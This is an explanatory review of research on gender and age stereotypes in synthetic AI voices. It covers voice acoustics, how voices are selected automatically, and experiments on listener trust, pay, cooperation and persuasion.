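# Gender and Age Stereotypes in AI Voices: Effects on Listeners and Audits of Automated Voice Selection

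## How does a synthetic voice come to sound female or male, young or old, and who picks it?

A synthetic voice is one produced by software, usually text-to-speech (TTS), which reads written text aloud. Customer-service lines, narrated videos and assistants like Siri and Alexa use these voices. Synthetic voices have no gender or age of their own, but listeners often attribute both to them. In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) played synthetic recordings to 15 people and asked them to describe the speakers in their own words. Of the 150 descriptions, 119 mentioned sex or gender and 82 mentioned age.

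According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), the identity listeners assign to a synthetic voice affects how credible, warm and competent the speaker seems, just as it does in human speech. So a person or program that picks a voice for an AI system also picks a gender and an age that listeners will react to. Some researchers study these reactions by playing voices to people, while others check which voices software chooses for which jobs and characters.

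### What listeners hear

Phoneticians divide a voice into a source and a filter. The source is the vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx. Its rate is the fundamental frequency (F0), measured in hertz and heard as pitch. The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The frequencies it strengthens, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another and account for much of a voice's timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness.

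Male puberty lengthens both the vocal folds and the vocal tract. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives average vocal fold lengths of 16 mm in men and 10 mm in women, and average vocal tract lengths of 18 cm and 15 cm. Longer folds vibrate more slowly, and a longer tract lowers the formants. A textbook approximation models the tract as a tube of length L, closed at the larynx and open at the lips. Its resonances include c/4L, 3c/4L and 5c/4L, where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm air. These are roughly 490, 1,460 and 2,430 Hz for an 18 cm tract, and 580, 1,750 and 2,920 Hz for a 15 cm tract. Real vowels shift these values considerably, but men's formants are still lower and closer together. *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice* reports that listeners can sometimes tell a speaker's sex from formant spacing alone.

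Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, identify pitch (F0) as the most robust predictor of perceived gender, with formants also playing a significant role. Some studies find that breathiness makes a voice sound more feminine, while others find no effect. Livelier intonation and more variation in loudness also tend to sound feminine.

*Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025) gives pitch ranges of 145–275 Hz for feminine voices and 80–165 Hz for masculine ones, which overlap between 145 and 165 Hz. Listeners do not consistently hear voices in that band as ambiguous, according to *From internal echoes to sharing experiences*. Resonance, intonation and the listener's own expectations often determine whether a voice sounds female or male. For ordinary human speakers, *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*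 found judgements of sex already near ceiling, with the longest recordings adding only 4% to accuracy. Synthetic voices have no anatomy to tie the cues together, so a designer can pair a low pitch with the formants of a short vocal tract. People who build gender-ambiguous voices blend masculine and feminine features on purpose.

Age changes the same cues. Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, measured the speech of 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93. Women's pitch in reading fell by about 0.8 Hz a year until age 60, then held steady. Men's stayed flat until about 60, then rose by 0.6 Hz a year. The gap between the sexes therefore shrinks from about 100 Hz among people in their twenties to about 60 Hz at the end of life.

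| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pitch range (De Cet and colleagues) | 145–275 Hz | 80–165 Hz |
| Median pitch in reading, ages 20–30 (Gisladottir and colleagues) | 223 Hz | 124 Hz |
| The same at 60 | 197 Hz | 124 Hz |
| The same at 90 | about 197 Hz | 136.5 Hz |

Older people also tend to speak more slowly. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, a study of 18 women and 18 men, the women aged 20 to 25 spoke 4.2 syllables a second and those aged 60 to 65 spoke 3.5. Experiments that change the speed of a recording can show whether listeners use speed to judge age. *Can you hear my age?* describes one in which a 20% speed-up made speakers aged 74 to 88 sound younger, while a 20% slow-down made middle-aged speakers sound older but had no effect on how old speakers in their twenties sounded.

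When asked to sound older, both men and women in the disguise study lowered their pitch, although the Icelandic men's pitch rose late in life. People's shared idea of how an old man sounds doesn't seem to quite match how old men actually sound. Listeners may accept a voice as "elderly" as much because it fits that idea as because it reflects the physical effects of ageing.

### What listeners make of it

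Stereotypes are built from shared ideas like these. *Disabled or Cyborg?* defines a stereotype as a socially shared belief about the members of a group that disregards their individuality. The claim that women have higher voices than men is a true statistical generalisation, but a listener who hears a woman's voice and infers that she will be kind is applying a stereotype.

In *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed that people judge groups mainly on warmth, meaning a group's intentions towards others, and competence, meaning its ability to carry out those intentions. In their model, people see high-status groups as competent and rival groups as cold. Many groups score high on one dimension and low on the other, so a belief that sounds like a compliment can still rank a group low. In Fiske and colleagues' account, for example, people like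 housewives as sweet and harmless. The same account describes elderly people as a group that others disrespect as incapable, and later work places them in the warm but incompetent cluster.

Buyers and designers describe voices with words for competence, such as "confident", "professional" and "authoritative", and words for warmth, such as "friendly", "kind" and "reassuring". Ross and colleagues note that people across cultures ascribe more status and agency to men and more social desirability to subordinated groups, including women. A request for a warm voice can therefore work as a request for a female one, even if nobody mentions gender.

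### Who picks the voice

Sometimes a company picks for everybody by setting a default voice or publishing a catalogue of voices. The big voice assistants long had female defaults, which have been controversial. Catalogues get less attention. The business-software company Salesforce publishes one for developers who build voice agents on its platform, with voices from the speech company ElevenLabs. It lists each voice's name, gender, identifier and a short description. The gender column contains only "Male" or "Female". There is no age column, but the descriptions often indicate age. One Spanish voice is "40 years old", a Malay one is a woman "in her mid-30s", and others are "mature" or "youthful". "Youthful" describes female voices more often than male ones, though the counts are small. If a developer doesn't specify a voice, the platform uses the default for the language, so a business can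 end up with a gendered voice that nobody there chose.

Alternatively, a developer or user picks a voice from such a catalogue or describes the one they want. A written description that steers how a TTS model sounds is called a style prompt, and it can be as concrete as "low-pitched, slow" or as loose as "act like a nurse". Gradium's *New voices*, a guide from a company that sells synthetic voices, explains that every Gradium voice starts as a written target with six fields, including gender and age band, which are "female" and "30 to 45" in the guide's example. The company then generates hundreds of candidates for the target, has crowd raters discard most of them, and keeps only those that beat its existing voices in head-to-head comparisons.

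Gradium reports that American listeners who judge voices for customer support tend to prefer effusive, higher-pitched female voices, while for long narration they tend to prefer lower-pitched male ones. The company calls these preferences "learned cultural associations rather than acoustic facts", but its selection procedure still builds them into its products. Its showcase voices include a British woman of 20 to 30, with "girly chatter", for a friendly receptionist, and an American man of 55 to 65, "projecting academic authority", for research podcasts. The pattern is not uniform, since the same page offers an Irish man of 40 to 55 for customer service. Gradium also reports that its catalogue of more than 360 voices is 50% female, but that figure doesn't show which voices are used for which work.

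Labels can also reinforce themselves. Ross and colleagues point out that if a platform labels certain voices "professional", a user who asks it for a professional voice will probably get similar voices. In their view, no acoustic feature makes a voice inherently professional. The label records a social judgement, which the software then presents as a property of the sound.

Finally, software can choose the voice for a text or a persona, and any step in which it does so is called automated voice selection. A persona is the character a developer gives an AI system, made up of a name, role, personality, background and, if the system speaks, a voice. Automated selection is useful to anyone who needs thousands of voices, such as for the characters in a game, but it leaves no obvious moment at which a person could object to a choice.

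### One persona, three systems

The persona "retired engineer who gardens" gives no gender and only implies an age. The stereotypes it might call up also conflict, since "engineer" suggests a competent man while "retired" suggests someone warm and past their best. A spoken version must still have a voice with some apparent gender and age, and three kinds of system make that choice at different points.

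*A language model infers the voice's attributes.* *Voicing Personas* (Lee, Kang and Shim, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a persona and infers attributes such as gender, age, tone, speed and pitch. The system turns these into a style prompt for Parler-TTS, a TTS model that takes written descriptions. For our engineer, the list might be male, elderly, analytical, slow and low-pitched, with "male" and "analytical" added by the model. If these additions reflect a stereotype, this is the easiest case to inspect, because the attributes are still text and a developer can read the list and delete an entry. Lee and colleagues took the attribute options from the most common labels in Parler-TTS's training data, so it is hard to request qualities that the data seldom describes.

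*A TTS model can take the description directly as input.* Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, gave Parler-TTS models a content prompt with the words to speak and a style prompt with an instruction such as "Act like a nurse". Our persona would go in as "Act like a retired engineer who gardens". The model turns that sentence into sound without first writing down a gender, so any association between engineers and male voices is stored in its learned parameters and shows up only in the audio. Some of these models favoured one gender even when the style prompt was empty, so a single recording of a male engineer may reflect that general tendency rather than an association with engineering. Audits therefore compare results with a baseline.

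Speaker assignment is the voice a speech model produces when nobody has specified one. *Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) studied it in Bark, a text-to-speech model from the company Suno. Bark offers ten preset English speakers, nine male and one female, but if the user selects none, it generates a voice from the script alone. A person's occupation can therefore influence the voice only if the script mentions it, as in "I worked as an engineer. These days I garden." If the script is "Your appointment is at three", the voice depends on chance and whatever Bark's training made likely. Because the speaker could change between runs, the researchers ran every sentence ten times. They also found that Bark responds to gender in text. A sentence that begins "My name is David" usually comes out in a male voice, and they conclude that the model infers gender when it converts text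 into "semantic tokens", its internal code for what to say. A stereotype about engineers could enter at the same stage, and the user would see no sign of it except the voice.

Most retired engineers are men, so a male voice for the engineer is a reasonable guess in any of the three systems. But a system that always makes the most likely guess gives every engineer a male voice, and listeners never hear a woman in that job. The auditor decides whether to compare the system with the real workforce, with equal shares of male and female voices, or with its own behaviour on neutral text, and the result can depend on that choice.

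### Three things that "reinforce" can mean

Writers on this subject often worry that AI voices "reinforce" stereotypes. The word covers three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A voice choice can follow a stereotype, as when a system gives a nurse a female voice and a plumber a male one. Researchers can show this by comparing the system's output with a baseline, without studying listeners.

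A voice can *trigger* a stereotype in a listener. For example, someone might expect more kindness or less technical skill because the voice sounds like a woman's. To show this, researchers need an experiment in which people hear the same words in different voices and their judgements differ.

A voice can spread a stereotype into how people treat each other. For example, someone who has spent years giving orders to a female-sounding assistant might come to expect more compliance from women. To show this, researchers have to measure users' attitudes or behaviour towards other people away from the device, preferably over a long period.

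The literature does not clearly separate following a stereotype from spreading it. Kuan and Lee write that Parler-TTS can reflect and potentially amplify society's gender biases. Their experiments measured the gender of generated voices, which can show whether the model follows stereotypes, but its amplifying effect on society remains a conjecture. De Cet and colleagues cite arguments that female assistants perpetuate an image of women as submissive and help to normalise harassment. Counting female voices cannot establish these effects.

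Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Giving a plumber a male voice may follow a stereotype without changing a listener's opinions. Conversely, a system that assigned voices at random would follow no stereotype, but a listener might still trust its tax adviser less if the adviser had a female voice.

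## Do people hold AI voices to gender stereotypes?

Sometimes they do. The best evidence comes from cases where the voice doesn't fit the gender stereotype for the task, such as a female voice explaining a technical subject. There is much weaker evidence that people rate female voices lower or follow them less regardless of the task. In a political persuasion experiment with about 4,300 Americans, male- and female-sounding AI callers were about equally persuasive.

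### The talking tutor

*Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green, 1997) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Forty people were tutored by a talking computer on a stereotypically masculine subject, technology, and a stereotypically feminine one, love and relationships. The material was the same for everyone, but some participants heard a female voice and others a male one. A second computer, also with a female or male voice, then praised the tutor's performance. Voice was the only gender cue, and the researchers did not pretend that a person was speaking.

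Participants then rated the computers, and their ratings matched all three stereotypes tested. They rated the tutor as more competent when its voice fitted the subject, as Zellou, Rácz and Barreda (2026) recount in *Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts*. They gave more weight to praise from a male voice. They also found the female-voiced evaluator less friendly than the male-voiced one, although both gave the same evaluation.

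Nass and collaborators explained such results with a claim known as "computers as social actors". People learn social habits from dealing with other people, and a few human-like cues trigger those habits even in someone who knows they are dealing with a machine. On this account, the tutor's voice is enough to trigger gender stereotypes, even in a listener who doesn't believe the tutor is a woman or has a gender at all.

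People carry only some of their social habits over to machines. Zellou and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) in which participants went along with wrong answers from human peers but not from robot peers. Researchers therefore have to test each stereotype separately.

Jones and Zellou (2024) revisited the tutoring experiment with modern synthetic voices in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. The tutor's accent affected listeners' social responses, but its gender did not. Attitudes may have changed in the 27 years between the studies, or listeners may have got used to talking computers. The first study's sample of 40 may also have made the original effects look larger or more general than they were.

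### When voice and task clash

The tutoring result, where the better voice depended on the subject, is an example of what psychologists call role congruity. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes the theory that people hold unspoken expectations about which roles and kinds of expertise fit women and men, and may see a speaker who violates them as less authoritative. In politics, for example, people tend to treat education, health care and aid to the poor as feminine issues, and crime, the economy and defence as masculine ones.

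Role congruity makes a different prediction from a general bias against female voices, and the two need different calculations. Suppose an experiment gives each voice a feminine and a masculine task, and listeners rate the result. A general bias would show up as a lower average for the female voice. A clash effect is a difference between differences:

clash effect = (female voice on feminine task − female voice on masculine task) − (male voice on feminine task − male voice on masculine task)

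Suppose, in an invented example, that listeners rate a female voice 5.5 out of 7 for relationships and 4.5 for technology, and a male voice 4.5 and 5.5. Both voices average 5, so there is no general bias. But the female voice scores 1 point higher than the male voice on relationships and 1 point lower on technology, so the clash effect is 1 − (−1) = 2 points. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that gender made no difference.

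In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, Joana Videira and David DeAndrea (2026) had participants rate the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Participants did not prefer either gender overall. Assistants they perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The task made no difference for assistants they perceived as masculine.

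If that asymmetry is real, a designer who wants one voice for every task would find a masculine one safer and choose it, even without believing that men are better at the job. But the key finding concerns how feminine the assistant seemed to participants, which an experimenter can't assign the way they assign a persona. People who hear a voice as extremely feminine may also think about gender a lot, and they might rate it lower on a masculine task for reasons that have little to do with its sound. The finding also covers apparent gender in general, which a designer can convey through a name or picture as well as a voice.

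Other work on tasks has mixed results. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, review studies in which people favoured masculine voices for information and feminine ones for social interaction, or trusted a feminine voice more for home automation and a masculine one more in an office. These findings fit role congruity well. But they also describe a study of Apple's assistant Siri in which researchers saw no gender bias on either functional tasks, such as arithmetic and looking things up, or social ones, such as humorous questions. Zellou and colleagues mention an experiment by Kuchenbrandt and colleagues (2014) in which a robot with a female or male guise instructed people sorting a sewing kit or a toolbox. Participants did worse with the sewing kit, the stereotypically female task, whichever guise the robot had.

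### Apologies, interruptions and new words

Mahmood and Huang criticise this research for relying mostly on questionnaires. In their own study, 40 people came in person to do online shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker that a researcher secretly operated, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The assistant had a feminine, masculine or gender-ambiguous voice, and when it made mistakes it apologised or offered compensation. The researchers collected ratings and recorded behaviour, including how often people interrupted and how they reacted nonverbally.

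When the assistant made a mistake, people saw it as warmer if it apologised and more competent if it compensated them, and they were more satisfied with compensation. The effect of the voice depended on the listener. Men preferred apologetic feminine assistants to apologetic masculine ones and reacted more socially to them. Men also interrupted more often than women did, but they interrupted every kind of voice.

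Comparing the voices suggests that men tend to interrupt any assistant more than women do, whatever its voice. If the researchers had tested only a feminine voice, men's interruptions would have looked like a response to its gender. The preference for apologetic feminine voices does fit a stereotype, since people expect women to apologise more. But 40 participants is a small sample for comparing twelve combinations of three voices, two repair strategies and two participant genders.

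Zellou and colleagues measured how well people learn, which is harder for people to adjust out of politeness. They built a mock language app called WordBot, in which one female and one male synthetic voice taught 16 invented words, each with a picture. In the aligning condition, the female voice taught words meaning things like "lipstick" and "flower", and the male voice taught words meaning things like "hammer" and "football". In the mismatching condition, the voices were swapped. Participants then heard the words again and had to identify the right object, first with the same voices and then with two new ones.

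Participants learned worse when the voice did not match the gender stereotype of what it taught, as when a male voice taught "lipstick". This favours the theory that people treat a speaker's identity as a clue to meaning, so a misleading clue slows them down. A competing theory predicted better memory for mismatches, because surprise draws attention and attention helps memory.

The researchers then gave male voices the average pitch and spectral qualities typical of female voices, and vice versa, but kept subtler features such as intonation. The gap between aligned and mismatched learning shrank. This ties the effect to the broad acoustic cues listeners usually use to recognise gender, and makes it less likely that the effect was an accident of the word lists.

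It is less clear what kind of stereotype the learning gap reflects. Zellou and colleagues cite an "auditory Stroop" task by Most and colleagues (2007), in which people took longer to classify a voice as male or female when it spoke a word with the opposite association, such as "football" in a woman's voice. A listener can have this association in memory without thinking that women know less about football. Guessing may also explain part of the gap. Participants who have forgotten a word can guess from the voice, and a guess based on stereotypes will tend to be right in the aligning condition and wrong in the mismatching one. In that case, the stereotype would affect performance without necessarily affecting how much people learned.

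### Paying Johanna, exploiting a "female" partner

*There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study in which 189 people did work tasks with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office. Participants received real money to divide between themselves and the assistant. This is a stronger measure of preference than ratings, because giving an assistant more left the participant with less. Participants gave an assistant called Johanna 10.25% less than one called Johan for the same work, and also perceived Johanna as less human-like.

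The same experiment compared a conventional chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, and a human avatar that sat beside the participant. People trusted the human-like assistants more and gave them more money, although they denied that the human likeness had swayed them. Johanna may therefore have been paid less partly because her avatar seemed less human, but gender bias may itself have lowered her humanness rating.

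Johan and Johanna differed in name and visible body. The pay gap is therefore evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to an AI persona, but it does not measure the effect of voice, so it does not establish a penalty for female voices.

People can treat an AI differently because of a gender label alone, even when it has no body or voice. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) describes a study of more than 400 people by researchers in Munich and Dublin. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by defecting on a partner who cooperates. A player may defect out of distrust, expecting the partner to defect, or to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate. Participants exploited partners labelled female and distrusted partners labelled male. They did so about as much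 with AI partners as with human ones, except that they exploited female-labelled AI more than human partners.

That extra exploitation may be due more to the partner being labeled an AI than to its being labeled female. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), the paper behind the press release, includes a breakdown of participants' defections that pools partners of all genders. Among women, exploitation accounted for 27.2% of defections against supposed humans and 38.4% against supposed AI. Among men, the shares were 32.1% and 43.0%, so the difference was about 11 percentage points in both groups. People seem to feel freer to take advantage of a machine, and the female label may add to this.

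The experiments on the exploitation of female-labelled agents and on men's preference for apologetic feminine assistants are good evidence that gender cues trigger stereotypes. Both measured how people treat the AI itself, not how they then treat other people. Writers sometimes draw broader conclusions from such results. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), for example, cites both findings as signs that bots may "reinforce and amplify" existing biases.

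### Four thousand phone calls

Political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested persuasion in live conversation in a 2026 *PNAS* study. Human studies had often found women less persuasive on politics than men, but the evidence was mixed, and any gap was hard to explain because women and men differ at once in how they sound, the phrases they use and how others see them. Dolan notes that even trained actors struggle to keep gendered speech habits constant in a live conversation. With an AI caller, researchers can change the voice while keeping the instructions the same.

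The team recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025 through the survey company Verasight. Participants first answered the same three questions about defence spending and aid to the poor: whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it makes democracy stronger. The researchers combined the answers into one score per issue. They then randomised participants within groups based on gender and party, so that each condition had a similar mix of women, men, Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half the participants discussed defence and half discussed aid.

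According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian online newspaper Век, the system transcribed what participants said, passed it to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and read the reply aloud in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents. In two or three minutes, the AI asked for each participant's position and argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, although the caller did not announce it again. After the call, the researchers measured attitudes a second time.

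On average, the calls moved people's opinions towards the AI's side. Whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to the size of the shift. People shifted more on defence than on aid, and women shifted more than men. The researchers could randomise the voice and topic but not the participants' gender, so other differences between the men and women might explain why the women shifted more.

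The clash effect reappears here in a weaker form. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary on the website of the university's AI lab, reports "important penalties" for female-coded voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalties for male-coded ones. Век describes the same result as a small drop in persuasiveness in an exploratory analysis of subgroups, which needs further testing. The more cautious description seems right, because researchers who examine many subgroups will find some differences by chance, and they did not single this one out beforehand.

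The AI caller always argued against the participant's own view, so sceptics of defence spending heard the case for raising it and supporters heard the case for cutting it. If a female voice were less persuasive when arguing for higher spending than for cuts, the reason could be that the two groups differ in how readily they change their minds. The fair comparison is between female and male voices that argued for the same position, because those listeners were assigned a voice at random.

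The null result can also be read in more than one way. Busby and colleagues used AI callers to learn about human politics, and Dolan summarizes their findings as showing that gender gaps in influence may depend less on how women sound than on which issues people discuss and who is listening. That inference holds only if the "computers as social actors" claim applies to persuasion. If people instead discount the gender of a caller they know is artificial, a human woman could still face a disadvantage that AI voices would not reveal. Because the experiment had no human callers for comparison, we can't tell which reading is right, but the result is useful evidence about AI voices under both.

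An even larger study, *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found similar results in five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. No voice worked best everywhere. Gender mattered only in combination with emotional tone, and the effects of voice features also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the kind of city and whether it was a weekend. These were real commercial calls, so customers were not trying to please an experimenter. But with so many combinations of conditions, some of the patterns may not recur elsewhere. The firmest result is that female and male voices did not differ consistently across emotional tones.

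### Why the experiments disagree

People do not seem to rate female AI voices lower in general, but they probably do rate some of them lower when the voice and the subject clash. Both conclusions hold up reasonably well, and the experiments that appear to contradict them mostly differ from each other in design.

| Experiment | What conveyed gender | What researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
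| Nass, Moon and Green | Voice | Ratings of a tutor and an evaluator | Ratings followed three stereotypes |
| Videira and DeAndrea | Apparent gender | Ratings of credibility | Feminine assistants gained or lost with the task |
| Mahmood and Huang | Voice | Ratings, interruptions, reactions | Men favoured apologetic feminine voices |
| Zellou and colleagues | Voice | Identification of new words | Worse when voice and meaning clashed |
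| Limerick (Landymore) | Name and avatar | Division of real money | 10.25% less for Johanna |
| Munich and Dublin (LMU) | Label | Choices in a game | More exploitation of "female" partners |
| Busby and colleagues | Voice | Change in political attitude | No overall gap, possible clash penalty |
| Jia and colleagues | Voice | Persuasion in commercial calls | Gender mattered only together with tone |

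**Ratings and behaviour.** A voice could change what someone thinks of a caller without changing whether they accept the caller's argument. Ticking "less competent" on a questionnaire has no consequences for the person doing it, and questions about the speaker draw attention to the speaker, while someone on a call about defence spending is thinking about the topic. The reverse can also happen, as when the Limerick participants paid more for human-like assistants but denied that the likeness had influenced them. Ratings are still useful, since a company may drop a voice that customers rate badly even if it does its job just as well. But they shouldn't be used as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

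An experiment comparing two groups of 20 has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for social psychology. With two groups of 2,150, roughly Busby's situation, the threshold is about 0.09. Busby's experiment could have missed a small general penalty for female voices, but it should have detected one big enough to matter much on a single call. A clash effect is harder to detect because it compares four groups instead of two. With the same 4,300 people, the threshold rises to about 0.17, so Busby's evidence on clashes is about half as precise as its evidence against a general gap.

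Statistically significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the true effect, because only large differences reach significance. This is a reason to treat the findings of Nass and of Mahmood and Huang as evidence that an effect can occur, but not as estimates of its size.

**One voice per gender.** Many experiments use a single female voice and a single male one. If people prefer the male one, it might be because it sounds male, or because it is clearer, warmer or has a nicer accent. More listeners don't solve this. Say that each listener hears one voice, with k voices and n listeners per gender. The random error in the measured gap then has a variance of

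2σ²ᵥ/k + 2σ²ₗ/n

where σᵥ is how much voices of the same gender vary in their effect on listeners and σₗ is how much listeners vary. As n grows, the part due to listeners disappears. The part due to voices does not, and with k = 1 it stays at its maximum. Suppose voices of one gender differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, measured in units of the spread among listeners. An experiment with one voice of each gender would then find a gap that is off by about 0.28 on average luck of the draw, in the sense of one standard deviation, even with a million participants. With seven voices for each gender it would be about 0.11.

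In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), Hackney, Zangari and colleagues asked 388 people to judge how extroverted four synthetic voices sounded, one introvert and one extrovert of each gender. Listeners could tell the two female voices apart but could not consistently do so with the two male ones. This may reflect the particular recordings rather than a difference in how people hear women and men, because each voice was a synthetic version of one person's recording, chosen from only 11 usable ones. The researchers warn that accent or speaking style could explain the differences, and the speakers' extroversion scores support that warning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two men had scored 1 and 7 and the two women 2.35 and 7. Listeners could distinguish the women despite the smaller difference in their scores, so something else about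 their recordings probably helped.

Busby's experiment is much stronger on this point because it used 14 voices. Zellou and colleagues also did better than most, because they tested new voices after the first pair and altered the acoustic cues directly. A repeat of the tutoring experiment would gain more from using a dozen voices for each gender than from adding a thousand listeners.

**Voice, name and body.** People learn an AI's gender directly from a name and a face but have to infer it from a voice. The Limerick and Munich–Dublin experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI's declared gender, and a voice may trigger a weaker or stronger response. *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (2024) tested health advisers that had both a voice and a virtual body. Women liked the adviser more than men did, whatever its gender,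 while advisers of the opposite gender to the participant showed some potential to attract more attention and encourage healthier snacks. These results concern the listener's gender and whether it matches the speaker's, not stereotypes about women or men as such. Comparing only the average responses to female and male agents would miss them.

Trust can also depend on the listener's gender. Mahmood and Huang describe a Siri study in which people tended to trust a voice of their own gender more, and a study of animated tutors in which female students preferred a female tutor but male students also rated the female tutor more favourably. Experiments with mostly male and mostly female participants could easily reach different conclusions, each accurate for the people tested.

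**The task.** Role congruity predicts no average effect if an experiment includes as many feminine tasks as masculine ones. Busby's tasks were split evenly between defence and aid, so an overall null result is compatible with penalties on particular tasks. How gendered a task is also matters. Listeners may have firm ideas about who knows about relationships, but none about who should set an alarm or read out an appointment. Voice assistants do many tasks of the second kind, which may be why the Siri study found no effect.

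**Length of contact.** Busby's calls lasted two or three minutes, and the other experiments used assistants that were unfamiliar to participants. At first contact, listeners know little about the speaker beyond what the voice suggests, so stereotypes can influence them most. Hackney and colleagues saw a similar pattern with personality. The signs that listeners perceived an agent's personality as similar to their own were strongest for the first agent they met. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year knows how often it makes mistakes and may care much less about how it sounds. Repeated use may instead strengthen the stereotype. Experiments on first impressions can't show which of these happens, and most people who own a voice assistant have been using it for much longer than these experiments lasted.

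## What do people expect of an AI voice that sounds young or old?

Listeners tend to associate older AI voices with experience, and younger ones with energy and ease with technology. These expectations appear when researchers ask people to describe voices, but they barely show up in trust ratings. The few experiments found small effects, which often depended on whether the voice sounded male or female. Most of the "older" voices they used sounded middle-aged, so there is hardly any evidence on how people respond to an AI that sounds 70.

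### Older people and the older voice

Pradhan, Erete and colleagues (2025), in *'No, not that voice again!'*, had older adults customise a voice assistant's human-like characteristics. Participants associated stereotypes with its age, gender and race, and had reasons both for customising these characteristics and for leaving them alone. Pradhan and colleagues argue that designers build such biases into assistants and so marginalise older adults. This kind of exercise can reveal people's beliefs when they choose a voice, but not whether they would trust a voice less if it went against those beliefs.

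For *I am old too!*, Rızvanoğlu and Yücel (2022) recruited 60 adults in Turkey, aged 65 to 75, who had never used a voice assistant. Each participant talked about the Covid-19 quarantine with a Google Home speaker, whose replies a researcher secretly controlled. The voice was always male, but some participants heard a "mature" one modelled on a 60-year-old and others a "young" one modelled on a 20-year-old.

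The researchers expected participants to feel closer to the mature voice, but most did not. They described it as deep, slow and rumbling, and the young voice as dynamic, enthusiastic and soft. One man said the slow speech made him feel old and wondered whether the assistant thought he was too old to understand. Fifty of the 60 participants believed they could learn new things from younger people, and some said this was because young people understand technology better. The conversation was about life in quarantine, which a 60-year-old might seem better able to advise on, so the mature voice seems to have clashed with the device more than with the topic.

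These were interviews, and the voices differed in speed as well as age. The young voice spoke at 1.25 times normal speed and the mature one at 0.9 times, so the young voice was almost 40% faster. Listeners of any age might find faster speech more energetic.

People make similar assumptions about each other. *The technological age* describes an experiment with 85 pairs of undergraduates, in which one student trained the other. The researchers used photographs and voice-altering software to make some of them seem older. Trainers expected less of older-seeming trainees on a technological task, and the training went worse. Everyone was 30 or younger, so real age differences in ability can't explain this. The experiment did not involve AI, and the photographs may have mattered more than the voices, but it shows that the stereotype the Turkish participants expressed can affect how people treat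 each other.

### Trust, warmth and persuasion

Kylie Goodman (2024), in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, ran the most careful experiment on trust. The 150 participants read 24 medical scenarios, each with three possible diagnoses. A synthetic voice then gave one of the diagnoses and recommended immediate care, an appointment or self-care. Everyone heard younger and older versions of a male and a female voice. Goodman made the male versions from one stock Amazon voice and the female versions from another, raising the pitch by 5% for the younger versions. For the older ones, Goodman lowered the pitch by 12%, slowed the speech by 15% and added a slight wobble.

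Listeners heard a modest age difference, judging the male voices to be 34 and 43 years old on average and the female voices 32 and 39. Average trust in the four voices ranged only from 3.18 to 3.29 on a five-point scale, and the choice of voice explained 2% of the variation. Listeners trusted the younger male voice most and said they were most likely to follow its advice.

The free comments were closer to the stereotypes. Eight people called the older male voice knowledgeable, and nine called it unfriendly, which almost nobody said of the others. People called only the two younger voices youthful or inexperienced. But little more than half of the participants commented on the voices, so the counts are small. Seven people described the younger male voice as human-like, compared with one for the other three voices together, so its small lead in trust may have come from sounding more natural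 rather than from its age or gender.

Goodman also reviews an experiment by Watkins (2021) on diabetes advice, in which listeners trusted a young female voice most. The two experiments' results differ on gender, but a younger voice was the most trusted in both. However, Watkins used different stock voices for the two ages, so listeners may have trusted the younger voices for reasons other than age.

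Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, found an age effect that depended on gender. They asked 335 people to imagine shopping with an assistant that read out product reviews. Each person heard one type of voice, either female or male and either 20 to 30 or 40 to 50 years old. The researchers conclude that middle-aged male and younger female voices are the most persuasive. However, the results would be simpler to describe as a penalty for middle-aged women's voices, because both differences in the pairwise comparisons involve the middle-aged female voice. It was less persuasive than the middle-aged male voice by 0.40 standard deviations and the younger female voice by 0.38.

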